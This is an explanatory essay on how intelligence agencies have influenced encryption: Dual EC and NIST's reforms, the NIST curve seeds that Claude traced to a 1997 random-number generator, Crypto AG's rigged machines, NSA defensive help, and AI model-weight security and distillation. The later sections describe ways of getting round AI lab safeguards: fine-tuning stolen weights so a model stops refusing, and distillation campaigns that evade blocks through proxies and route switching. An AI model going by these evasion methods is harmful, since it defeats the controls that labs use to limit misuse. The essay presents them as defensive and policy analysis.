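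Castro and Staten also made their estimates before the September 2013 reports about weakened encryption, so they were estimating the cost of the fear that American companies would hand over stored data. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) describes a separate industry worry that the weakened standard was hurting American sellers of products that rely on encryption. None of these estimates measures that damage separately.

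### What NIST changed

NIST dropped the Dual EC generator from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014 and reviewed how it had come to be included in the standard. Kostyuk and Landau think the main problem was that NIST did not expect the NSA to act as an adversary. NIST had asked whether anyone had corrupted Dual EC and found no evidence, but it had not asked whether someone *could* have, which would have produced a different answer.

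NIST's director then asked for an outside review. The seven reviewers included RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. They saw NIST's records and questioned its staff, but the NSA's own procedures were outside their remit. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and a standing NIST committee drew up the recommendations. In its July 2014 report, the committee wrote that NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

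NIST needed more cryptography experts. It had four cryptographers on staff when it approved Dual EC, and more than three times as many by 2019. In its reply to the review, NIST (2015) reported directing another $6 million to cryptographic work. It also promised to publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. The final rules of 2016 added that NIST would accept proposals only in writing and would name any agency that helped design a standard. Under those rules, the 2006 standard would have had to credit the NSA with Dual EC instead of listing only two NIST employees.

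Rivest had asked for every communication between NIST and the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record, including the monthly meetings of their technical staff. NIST's rules still leave those conversations private. People can appeal if NIST breaks its own procedures, but not because they think a standard is bad.

### Why cryptographers kept working with NIST

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key systems now in use, so in 2015 NIST began work on post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such machines. NIST again needed help from cryptographers around the world, and it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries on six continents. Kostyuk and Landau treat this as strong evidence that NIST had recovered, and conclude that it remained the only credible supplier of internationally trusted encryption standards.

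The recovery of trust in American standards has been credited partly to goodwill from an earlier contest. In 1997 NIST asked for a replacement for DES and let researchers everywhere attack the entries in public. Only one of the fifteen full submissions came from a team made up entirely of US citizens. The NSA did not enter, and two Belgians designed the winner, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA later approved AES for classified information.

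NIST also had no serious rival. The European Union leaves national security to its member states, and several senior European cryptographers told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a common European effort. People trusted Chinese and Russian standards even less than American ones. A large company could pay for a contest, but people would suspect it of favouring its own designs.

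The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for success. Many of the people interviewed had worked with NIST for years. One of them, Steve Lipner, chaired a federal board that advises on computer security, and Landau had served on it too. An anonymous cryptographer gave a practical reason for taking part, that an algorithm NIST chose would be "used all over the world". Someone could want that without trusting NIST much, and people who doubted NIST would keep using its standards if they had no alternative.

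Still, an open contest requires less trust than Dual EC did. The designers identify themselves and explain their work, and their competitors have an incentive to look for flaws. NIST can pick a poor winner, but it would struggle to adopt a design that no outsider had examined.

### The NSA's own ciphers

The NSA had a harder time when it offered designs under its own name. In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, it published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power. It then asked ISO, the international body that had adopted Dual EC in 2005, to make them standards.

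Both ciphers are simple. Speck splits a block of data into two halves and mixes them with a key using only addition, XOR and moving bits around. It has no large unexplained constants like Dual EC's P and Q, and the published attacks work only on versions with fewer rounds. But an agency may know an attack that outsiders have not discovered, as the NSA did with DES in the 1970s.

Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, wanted to know how the NSA had judged the ciphers' security. In 2017 the agency offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee still abandoned the proposal in 2018. Kostyuk and Landau attribute the rejection to the NSA's continued refusal to explain the security reasoning behind the designs. Most DES users had accepted a similar lack of explanation in 1977.

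Speck also drew suspicion outside ISO. Google had planned to use it to encrypt cheap Android phones that were too slow for AES, but dropped the plan in 2018 after criticism and designed a different method. Although one ISO group had rejected Speck and its companion cipher Simon, another approved both for radio tags that same year.

The delegates' rejection of the NSA is only partial counter-evidence to Kostyuk and Landau's argument, because they did not reject NIST, and a cipher from Russia's main security agency also failed to become an ISO standard at the time. The rejection does show that NIST's recovery depended on keeping a visible distance from the NSA.

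### Bernstein and the post-quantum standards

Daniel Bernstein doubts that the distance between NIST and the NSA is real. Kostyuk and Landau call him "largely an outlier" for suspecting that the NSA still had a private channel to NIST. In July 2022 NIST chose Kyber, a system for agreeing on keys, as its main post-quantum encryption method. The next month Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the process.

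In 2023 he also accused NIST of overstating the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version. He said it had multiplied the numbers of steps in two parts of an attack when it should have added them. If each part took 2^40 steps, for example, adding them would give 2^41 steps, which is feasible, but multiplying them would give 2^80.

Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, told New Scientist that NIST disagreed with the analysis and that the question had no scientifically certain answer. NIST still considered Kyber-512 at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, though Moody recommended the larger Kyber-768 in practice. NIST standardized all three sizes of Kyber as ML-KEM in 2024.

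Bernstein helped design one of Kyber's rivals, so he had an interest in the outcome, but that does not affect whether his arithmetic is right. A better reason to doubt that Kyber has a deliberate backdoor is that a mostly European team designed it in the open. The NSA could have influenced the choice between candidates or their key sizes, but it did not supply Kyber's design, whereas it had supplied Dual EC's.

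By 2025 the argument had moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS. Browsers were already combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker would have to break both. A new proposal would let programs use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected that this removed a safeguard that added little overhead, and that it suited the NSA, which does not require the second layer in systems that handle national security information. Supporters replied that the option was simpler, that some customers needed it and that nobody else had to use it. The working group's chairs took up the proposal that spring over his objections, and its members were still debating it at the end of the year.

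Bernstein has not shown that ML-KEM is weak, but his case for keeping the second layer doesn't depend on sabotage by the NSA. SIKE, another post-quantum method, had survived years of review and reached the fourth round of NIST's process when two researchers broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve method would still have had the older protection.

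### The elliptic curves' unexplained seeds

Suspicion of the NSA also fell on the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their general form as:

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

Here "mod *p*" means that only the remainder after division by a large prime *p* counts. As far as anyone knows, almost any *b* should give a secure curve. The worry was that the NSA knew of a rare kind of weak curve and had chosen *b* to produce one.

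The standard contained a partial safeguard. The NSA calculated *b* from the hash of a 160-bit number called a seed, rather than picking *b* directly, and anyone can repeat that calculation. But a designer can try many seeds and keep the one that gives a convenient curve. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, trying a million seeds would probably find one.

Few people objected before 2013. In September 2014 Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the curves, to ask about the seeds. Solinas recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words or the procedure. He died in 2023. Amateurs kept hashing possible jokes to find the original, and Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

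Specialists disagreed about how serious the danger was. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that to plant weak curves, the NSA would have needed to know of a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than fifteen years. The agency's defensive side had also produced the curves at a time when it was pushing for strong public encryption. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange replied with a way to use 70 bits of free choice in the seed to generate a curve from a hypothetical weak class.

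The doubts affected official decisions. The 2014 reviewers recommended that NIST generate new curves through a public process. NIST acknowledged "legitimate questions" about where the existing ones came from, although it knew of no attack on them, and began to reconsider the whole set. Researchers at Microsoft developed a method for generating curves that left the designer no room for choice.

Many developers instead chose Curve25519, which Bernstein had proposed in 2005. Google adopted it for web connections without first consulting NIST, and other companies followed. They did so partly out of suspicion, but also because the curve was fast and came with working code. Kostyuk and Landau regard the charges against the NIST curves as baseless but agree that the charges made standards groups consider replacements. Even P-256 lost trust because Dual EC used it, although the danger in Dual EC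 came from its two points, not the curve.

### How Claude found the seeds' origin

The answer came in October 2026 from Anthropic, whose staff had earlier tried the joke theory without success. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s and wrote software to look for traces of one.

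The first clue came from a related group of curves that hardly anyone uses. In some of their seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases. One common generator, supplied with the C programming language, produces exactly this pattern. It keeps a 48-bit number *X* as its state and updates it with a fixed rule:

*X*′ = (25,214,903,917 × *X* + 11) mod 2^48

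The seeds of the better-known curves were harder, because each contains only eight bits from each of twenty successive states. Claude used a standard mathematical technique to find states that fitted all twenty bytes. Such a fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 2^48 possible states and 2^160 possible seeds, so a truly random seed has about a one in 2^112 chance of matching any state.

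The rule also works in reverse. Claude stepped the generator back, by about 36,800 steps in the case of P-256, until it reached a state of the kind the generator has when a program starts it from the computer's clock. That state contains the time. Valsorda wrote a separate program that regenerates the seeds from these times:

| Curve | Clock time (UTC) | Position of published seed | Usable seeds passed over first |
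|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The NSA's program skipped several seeds that would have produced acceptable curves (last column), and nobody has found the rule it followed. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have rejected about half of them.

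Even if the NSA had deliberately skipped usable seeds, it would have had barely 30 bits of choice, allowing for any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first sixteen usable seeds after it. Bernstein and Lange's method needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options.

Solinas had apparently been honest about the curves, though he was mistaken about how he made them. Nobody could check his account, so it could not have settled the matter even if it had been accurate. A note written in 1997 with five clock times and a few lines of code would have settled it.

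Valsorda says that most practitioners had no serious concerns about the NIST curves even before the discovery, but that the speculation had damaged confidence in sound cryptography. He now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519. He adds that the recommendation will not matter for long, since post-quantum signatures are about to replace both.

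## Crypto AG: a company secretly owned by intelligence agencies

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments for more than half a century. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it and made sure they could read many of its customers' messages. Intelligence agencies' own records have confirmed the old suspicions about the company, whereas nobody has proved that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC.

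*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on two internal histories, one that the CIA finished in 2004 and one that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The agencies were describing their own success, so the histories are better evidence of what the agencies did than of how useful it was.

### A dinner in Washington

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, spent part of the Second World War in the United States, where a typewriter factory built about 140,000 of his small, hand-cranked cipher machines for the army. After returning to Sweden, he designed a better machine, which briefly stumped American codebreakers. US officials worried that he would sell it to everyone.

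In 1951 Hagelin had dinner at a Washington club with an old friend, William Friedman, the best-known American codebreaker of the time. They reached what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding". Hagelin would sell his best models only to countries the United States approved, and everyone else would get older, weaker ones. In return, the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 for lost sales. American agencies argued over the terms for years, but Hagelin kept his side from the start. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew the agreement, plus $70,000 a year. It also gave the company money for marketing, so that Crypto would win contracts over rivals.

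At this stage the Americans were only influencing who could buy which machine. Some officials wanted to tamper with the machines too, but Friedman thought Hagelin would refuse. In the mid-1960s electronic circuits began to replace gears, and Hagelin needed outside help with the new technology. The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto released in 1967.

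### Machines that looked sound

Many cipher machines generate a long stream of characters and combine it with the message. If the stream is random and never repeats, an eavesdropper can't work out the message from the encrypted text. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a designer could build a circuit whose stream looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

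A small example shows why repetition is dangerous. Suppose a machine counts A as 0 and Z as 25, and moves each letter of a message forward, going back to A after Z, by the next number in its stream. The stream repeats, so the machine uses the same four numbers to encrypt two different four-letter words.

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the stream | 7 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
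| ARMY, encrypted | H | K | P | U |
| NAVY, encrypted | U | T | Y | U |
| Steps from the first encrypted word to the second | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The stream moved both words by the same amounts, so it has no effect on the last row. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first word is ARMY can move its letters forward by 13, 9, 9 and 0 to get NAVY. In longer messages a wrong guess would produce nonsense, so readable text confirms the guess. The eavesdropper can then work out the stream and decrypt anything else that used the same part of it.

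Crypto's customers had their own experts, so the weaknesses in its products had to be subtle. The agencies later agreed that these weaknesses must be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes if found. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the rigged designs sometimes cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds. Crypto always made at least two versions of a product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for the rest.

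### Hiding the owners

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA feared that he would die or sell the company to someone else. French intelligence had already offered to buy it jointly with the Germans. The CIA joined the Germans instead, on the condition that they exclude the French. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy Crypto for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally.

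A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so the owners' names did not have to appear in official records. Only one member of the new board, the manager Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. The German company Siemens advised Crypto in exchange for 5% of Crypto's sales, and executives often told engineers that the strange algorithms they received came from Siemens. Crypto's sales more than tripled in five years, to over 51 million Swiss francs in 1975. The agencies shared the profits, and according to the German history, the BND handed over the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park.

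Crypto's chief executives knew the secret, but most of its 250 or so employees did not, and the engineers kept finding the flaws. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, had apparently repaired the machines while visiting Damascus to deal with complaints. The chief executive fired him, which infuriated the CIA because it would rather have kept him quiet on the payroll.

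The next year Crypto hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested one model and concluded that they could break its code by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. She later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. Managers noticed only after the factory had built it into 50 machines. They sold those machines to banks and put the weak algorithm back into the rest.

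In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as Crypto's scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met American and German codebreakers to agree on new designs, which he gave to the engineers, few of whom felt able to challenge someone of his reputation. He also reassured customers. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that the British had read messages encrypted on its Crypto machines. Argentina kept buying from Crypto after Widman went to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler, but that the company's main product was "unbreakable".

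### What the agencies learned

More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the histories list at least 62 customers. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company and never bought from it, but the NSA learned something about them from other countries' messages.

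Iran was one of the best sources of intelligence. According to the CIA history, American spies could read 80 to 90% of its messages. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, told Miller that the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how Iran's leaders were reacting to American proposals. Iran still held the hostages for 444 days. The histories give few details of how governments used the intelligence, so its effect on events is hard to judge.

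Inman had no regrets about the operation, which gave American leaders information on large parts of the world. Switzerland benefited too. Swissinfo reports that the eavesdropping helped in a hostage case in Libya, and quotes Philippe Bauer, a member of the later parliamentary inquiry, who said it had served the country.

The owners could not keep the weaknesses to themselves. Anyone who learned how a weakened Crypto machine worked could try to break its messages, whereas the suspected backdoor in Dual EC would have helped only someone who knew a secret number. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), five European countries exchanged details of the weakened algorithms in an alliance formed in 1976. Swiss intelligence, which was not a member, got the details separately.

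### The salesman in Tehran

Iran had been suspicious of Crypto's machines since 1986, when President Reagan described messages between Libya and its East Berlin embassy about the bombing of a disco. His remarks showed that the Americans had decrypted the messages, and the Iranians knew that Libya used Crypto machines. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen.

Bühler could not reveal the owners or the rigged machines because he knew nothing about them. The Iranians held him for nine months, and Swiss officials who visited him reported that he was in a bad mental state. They released him after Crypto paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. The CIA refused to contribute, citing the US policy against paying ransoms.

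Bühler came home suspecting that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, and told Swiss journalists so. Crypto's chief executive went on television to deny charges that he knew were true. According to the CIA history, his performance "may have saved the program". At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

The affair frightened the Germans, who had long objected to the Americans selling weakened machines to allies such as Italy and Spain. In 1993 the BND sold its half to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto soon stopped making money and survived on American funds until 2018, when its owners sold what was left for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman, bought the international business. He had heard the allegations but dismissed them as rumours, partly because he assumed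 that the foreign governments still buying from Crypto had tested its products thoroughly.

### The Swiss inquiry

The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed who owned Crypto AG in February 2020. Schneier (2020) pointed out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known the machines were rigged, but that the documents were new. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

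The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) then investigated what Swiss officials had known. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak devices. The service did not stop the exports but collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

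The committee considered it legal to use the company to spy on foreign countries together with the Americans, but wrong to keep this from the country's political leaders. No defence minister knew until 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the federal police tried to find out who owned Crypto and had to give up, although another part of the government knew. The committee itself had asked about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, and nobody mentioned the company.

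Only the foreign intelligence service's successive heads and at most two of its other employees had known. In 2017 the director of the agency that had absorbed the service learned how his staff could read messages encrypted by the machines, and declined to accept a note on what to do next. The committee asked the government to decide how far such operations may go, and wanted officials to consider the consequences for Switzerland and for a company's employees before starting one.

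The committee believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, which could inspect and influence the designs. But buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security. Another Swiss firm, which SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure devices to federal agencies.

### The case against

Crypto's customers included military dictatorships, but also Ireland, the Vatican and the United Nations. They all paid for protection, but those sold rigged versions got equipment that made them easier to spy on. Few governments complained in 2020. Swissinfo suggests complaining would have meant admitting negligence, so their silence doesn't show that they suffered little harm.

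Employees had cheated customers without knowing it, and some had taken risks in countries such as Iran without the chance to weigh them. Spoerndli used to tell himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were doing, but now calls this "a cheap self-excuse". His old argument would be stronger if the Americans had regularly used what they read to stop atrocities. They tracked the assassination campaigns of South American dictators, but the histories largely leave out what the Americans did in response.

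### What ownership added

The NSA was designing Crypto's machines three years before the CIA owned any of the company. The purchase gave the agencies control over hiring, sales and repairs, and the arrangement no longer depended on one old man's goodwill.

Ownership also let the agencies decide which customers got weak encryption. They could sell a secure machine to one government and a weak one to its neighbour, then send an expert to calm the neighbour's doubts. A flaw in a published standard such as DES or Dual EC exposed Americans as well as foreigners, and outsiders could study the design. RSA's reported contract with the NSA covered a default setting that developers could change. Full ownership was the most complete form of capture, but Crypto's engineers still noticed the weaknesses.

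### An open stake in OpenAI

In 2026 the US government discussed owning part of an AI lab, this time in public. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the talks "very preliminary". OpenAI presents the idea as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, and wants other labs to give up similar stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory 50% stake. The government set a recent precedent in August 2025, when it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware.

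The OpenAI talks had produced no announced deal by early December 2026. The administration would probably need congressional approval to hold the shares, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* predicted that government stakes in AI firms would probably never materialise.

A 5% stake held openly would be very different from the secret ownership of Crypto AG. Customers would know about the shareholder and could go elsewhere, journalists and legislators could ask questions, and 5% would not normally give the government control. The more obvious danger is a conflict of interest because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest in a company whose model releases it might need to limit.

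Disclosing the stake would not reveal what officials privately asked the company to do. Officials could also make such requests without a stake, since Hagelin was restricting his sales for the Americans nineteen years before they bought his company.

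## Agency help with defence, from Google in 2010 to AI model weights

In January 2010 Google announced that intruders had broken into its networks and targeted its source code. They had also accessed the Gmail accounts of human rights activists in China, Europe and the United States. Google said the attack came from China, and experts counted more than thirty other large companies among the targets. Google asked the NSA for help, whereas Crypto AG's customers did not know that intelligence agencies were involved in that company.

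### What Google asked for

*Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2010) described the planned agreement, citing anonymous sources. The NSA would look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software and judge how skilled the intruders were. It could draw on its records of "signatures", traces left by earlier attacks that a network can use to recognise and block the same attackers. Google would describe the malicious code it had found, but would not hand over users' emails or searches.

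Landau thinks Google's choice of the NSA was sensible because no other government agency had the expertise. Civil liberties groups were alarmed. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, German (2010) objected in *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!* that the NSA is mainly a spy agency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the NSA's records of its dealings with Google. EPIC (2011) explained that it worried the NSA might be developing technical standards that would make surveillance easier.

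The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2012). The judges held that any contact with a company counts as an "activity" the agency may keep secret, even if the company contacted the agency first. They added that companies might hesitate to ask for help if the public could find out. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy means outsiders still can't tell what the NSA did for Google or whether it worked.

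Google began encrypting all Gmail traffic by default within days of its announcement. Yahoo and Microsoft did not follow until October 2013, when documents from Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been intercepting traffic between American companies' data centres, apparently including Google's. News of the agency's spying may have improved email security more than its advice did.

### Help that outsiders can check

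Better evidence comes from help the NSA gave in public. At a standards meeting in 1995, employees of RSA Data Security were casting doubt on elliptic-curve encryption, a rival to their own product. According to an account Landau quotes, an NSA representative left to make a phone call, then returned and announced that the agency considered the method secure enough for the whole US government, which settled the argument. Elliptic-curve keys can be about a tenth as long as equally secure RSA keys, which suited early mobile phones with little memory.

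The NSA also tested the security and speed of the ciphers entered in NIST's contest for AES. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, which enlarged the market for products that used the cipher. In 2005 it approved Suite B, a full set of published methods for securing a network. Richard George, who had defended the agency's work on DES, wanted fire crews to be able to buy secure radios at an ordinary electronics shop, though criminals could also have bought them there.

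The government had practical reasons to want good commercial security. Defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, and in 1994 the defence secretary told contractors to use commercial products unless only a custom design would meet the need. American forces were also fighting beside temporary allies, and needed secure radios they could share without revealing secret technology. The help is more credible because weak products would have harmed the government too.

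Landau thinks it unlikely that the NSA's defensive work was a decoy for its spying, as some people suspected. The agency's hackers could get around many of the protections its defenders recommended, but they apparently used their best tools only on selected targets, while everyone could use the protections. Still, a company could not assume that advice from the defensive side was safe. Extended Random, a TLS proposal that would have made Dual EC easier to attack, was written mainly by a technical director on that side.

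### Deciding whether to report a flaw

An agency helps most directly by telling a software maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The rules for that process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

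The process works as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which tells the other agencies.
2. Agencies with an interest in the flaw say whether they agree with the finder's recommendation to disclose or keep it.
3. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter.
4. If that fails, a board decides by majority vote. It includes the intelligence agencies, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.
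5. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally informs the maker within a week. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The members weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and what intelligence it could yield. They also consider how the decision would affect American companies and relations with allies.

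The NSA runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes, although the agency has an obvious interest in keeping some flaws secret. Other departments also vote, which limits this conflict of interest. The rules exempt some flaws, including those that a partner or supplier shared on condition of secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. It did not say how long it had used any of them first, and the rest may have included the most dangerous ones.

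### One Windows flaw kept, another reported

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An attacker could run a program on another computer by sending it specially built messages over a network, without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and former officials told the paper that it had produced a great deal of intelligence.

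A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained a collection of the agency's tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

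The victims had two months to install the fix, so the NSA is not solely to blame. But if it had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable. That November, the government published its rules for disclosing flaws, partly in response to the Shadow Brokers' leak, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

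In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a serious flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft. The flaw concerned the certificates that computers use to check who made a program or runs a website. In an elliptic-curve certificate, the public key *K* is a point calculated from a private number *k* and a fixed starting point G:

*K* = *k*G

Outsiders can't work out the private number *k* from *K* and the starting point *G*. But Windows allowed a certificate to specify its own starting point, and when Windows compared that certificate with a trusted one, it checked *K* but not *G*. An attacker could copy a trusted *K*, use it as the starting point, and use 1 as the private number, since *K* = 1 × *K*. Windows would then accept the attacker's signature as that of the trusted organisation. The suspected backdoor in Dual EC also depends on who chooses the points.

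Microsoft released a fix on the day of the announcement and said it had seen no attacks using the flaw. Outside researchers built working attacks within about a day, which shows how useful the flaw would have been to an intelligence agency. This is the best public example of the NSA giving up such an opportunity to protect ordinary users. However, the NSA chose to publicise this case, so it is weak evidence of how often the agency makes the same choice.

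As AI models find more flaws, keeping one secret is becoming riskier because others are more likely to discover it. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a new scheme to coordinate the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws found by AI.

### What stolen model weights would give a thief

The model weights that frontier AI companies keep secret are more valuable than most source code. A training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone who steals the resulting weights avoids that cost.

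Stealing the weights also lets the thief avoid the controls a lab has over its customers, such as monitoring their use, closing their accounts or refusing to serve a country. The thief can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or study it privately for ways to trick the lab's own version. A lab that discovers the theft cannot recall the copy, whereas a company whose encryption key leaks can at least replace the key.

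Stolen weights are of limited use to a thief, who still needs expensive chips to run a large model for many users and does not automatically learn how to train the next one. Newer models will also overtake the stolen one, perhaps within months.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could send them out in a little over two hours. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same theft would take about three months, giving staff much longer to notice.

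### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the government, proposed five levels of security for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop. The figures give the rough scale of one attack.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
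| 1 | Amateur | 1 | days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable state agencies, top-priority operation | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that no lab could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. An attacker at that level can bribe employees, intercept communications or tamper with equipment before delivery. It may also have methods years ahead of anything publicly known, which a lab cannot easily design defences against. RAND's proposed measures included networks cut off from the outside world and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights. Few companies would choose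 to accept such restrictions while their competitors did not.

Labs have acknowledged the gap in their defences against states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, but not against states that specifically target the company. Anthropic also began limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights.

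For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. They concluded that labs, governments and large companies had yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that no lab could handle threats from states on its own. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important step, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents.

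These findings are not fully independent of RAND's earlier ones, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments and could profit from the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this interest and had reviewers look for bias. It is a reason for caution about how much testing the labs should buy, but it hardly weakens the argument that a company will struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

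### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on its answers. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of use.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), issued in September, accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the firms had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

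The firms allegedly hid behind "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests on to American models and conceal their origin. They also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Their software switched to another route if a lab blocked one, and checked the answers for signs that the lab was deliberately making them worse.

The agencies recommended that labs look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They also advised labs to share what they find with other labs, cloud companies and resellers, since each may see only a small part of a campaign. Finally, they recommended that labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training.

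The last measure could harm honest customers, because a lab that wrongly suspects someone would be selling them a worse product without telling them. Crypto AG deliberately sold its customers a worse product, for a very different reason, and they also had trouble detecting it. Blocking an account is easier to justify because the customer knows about it and can appeal.

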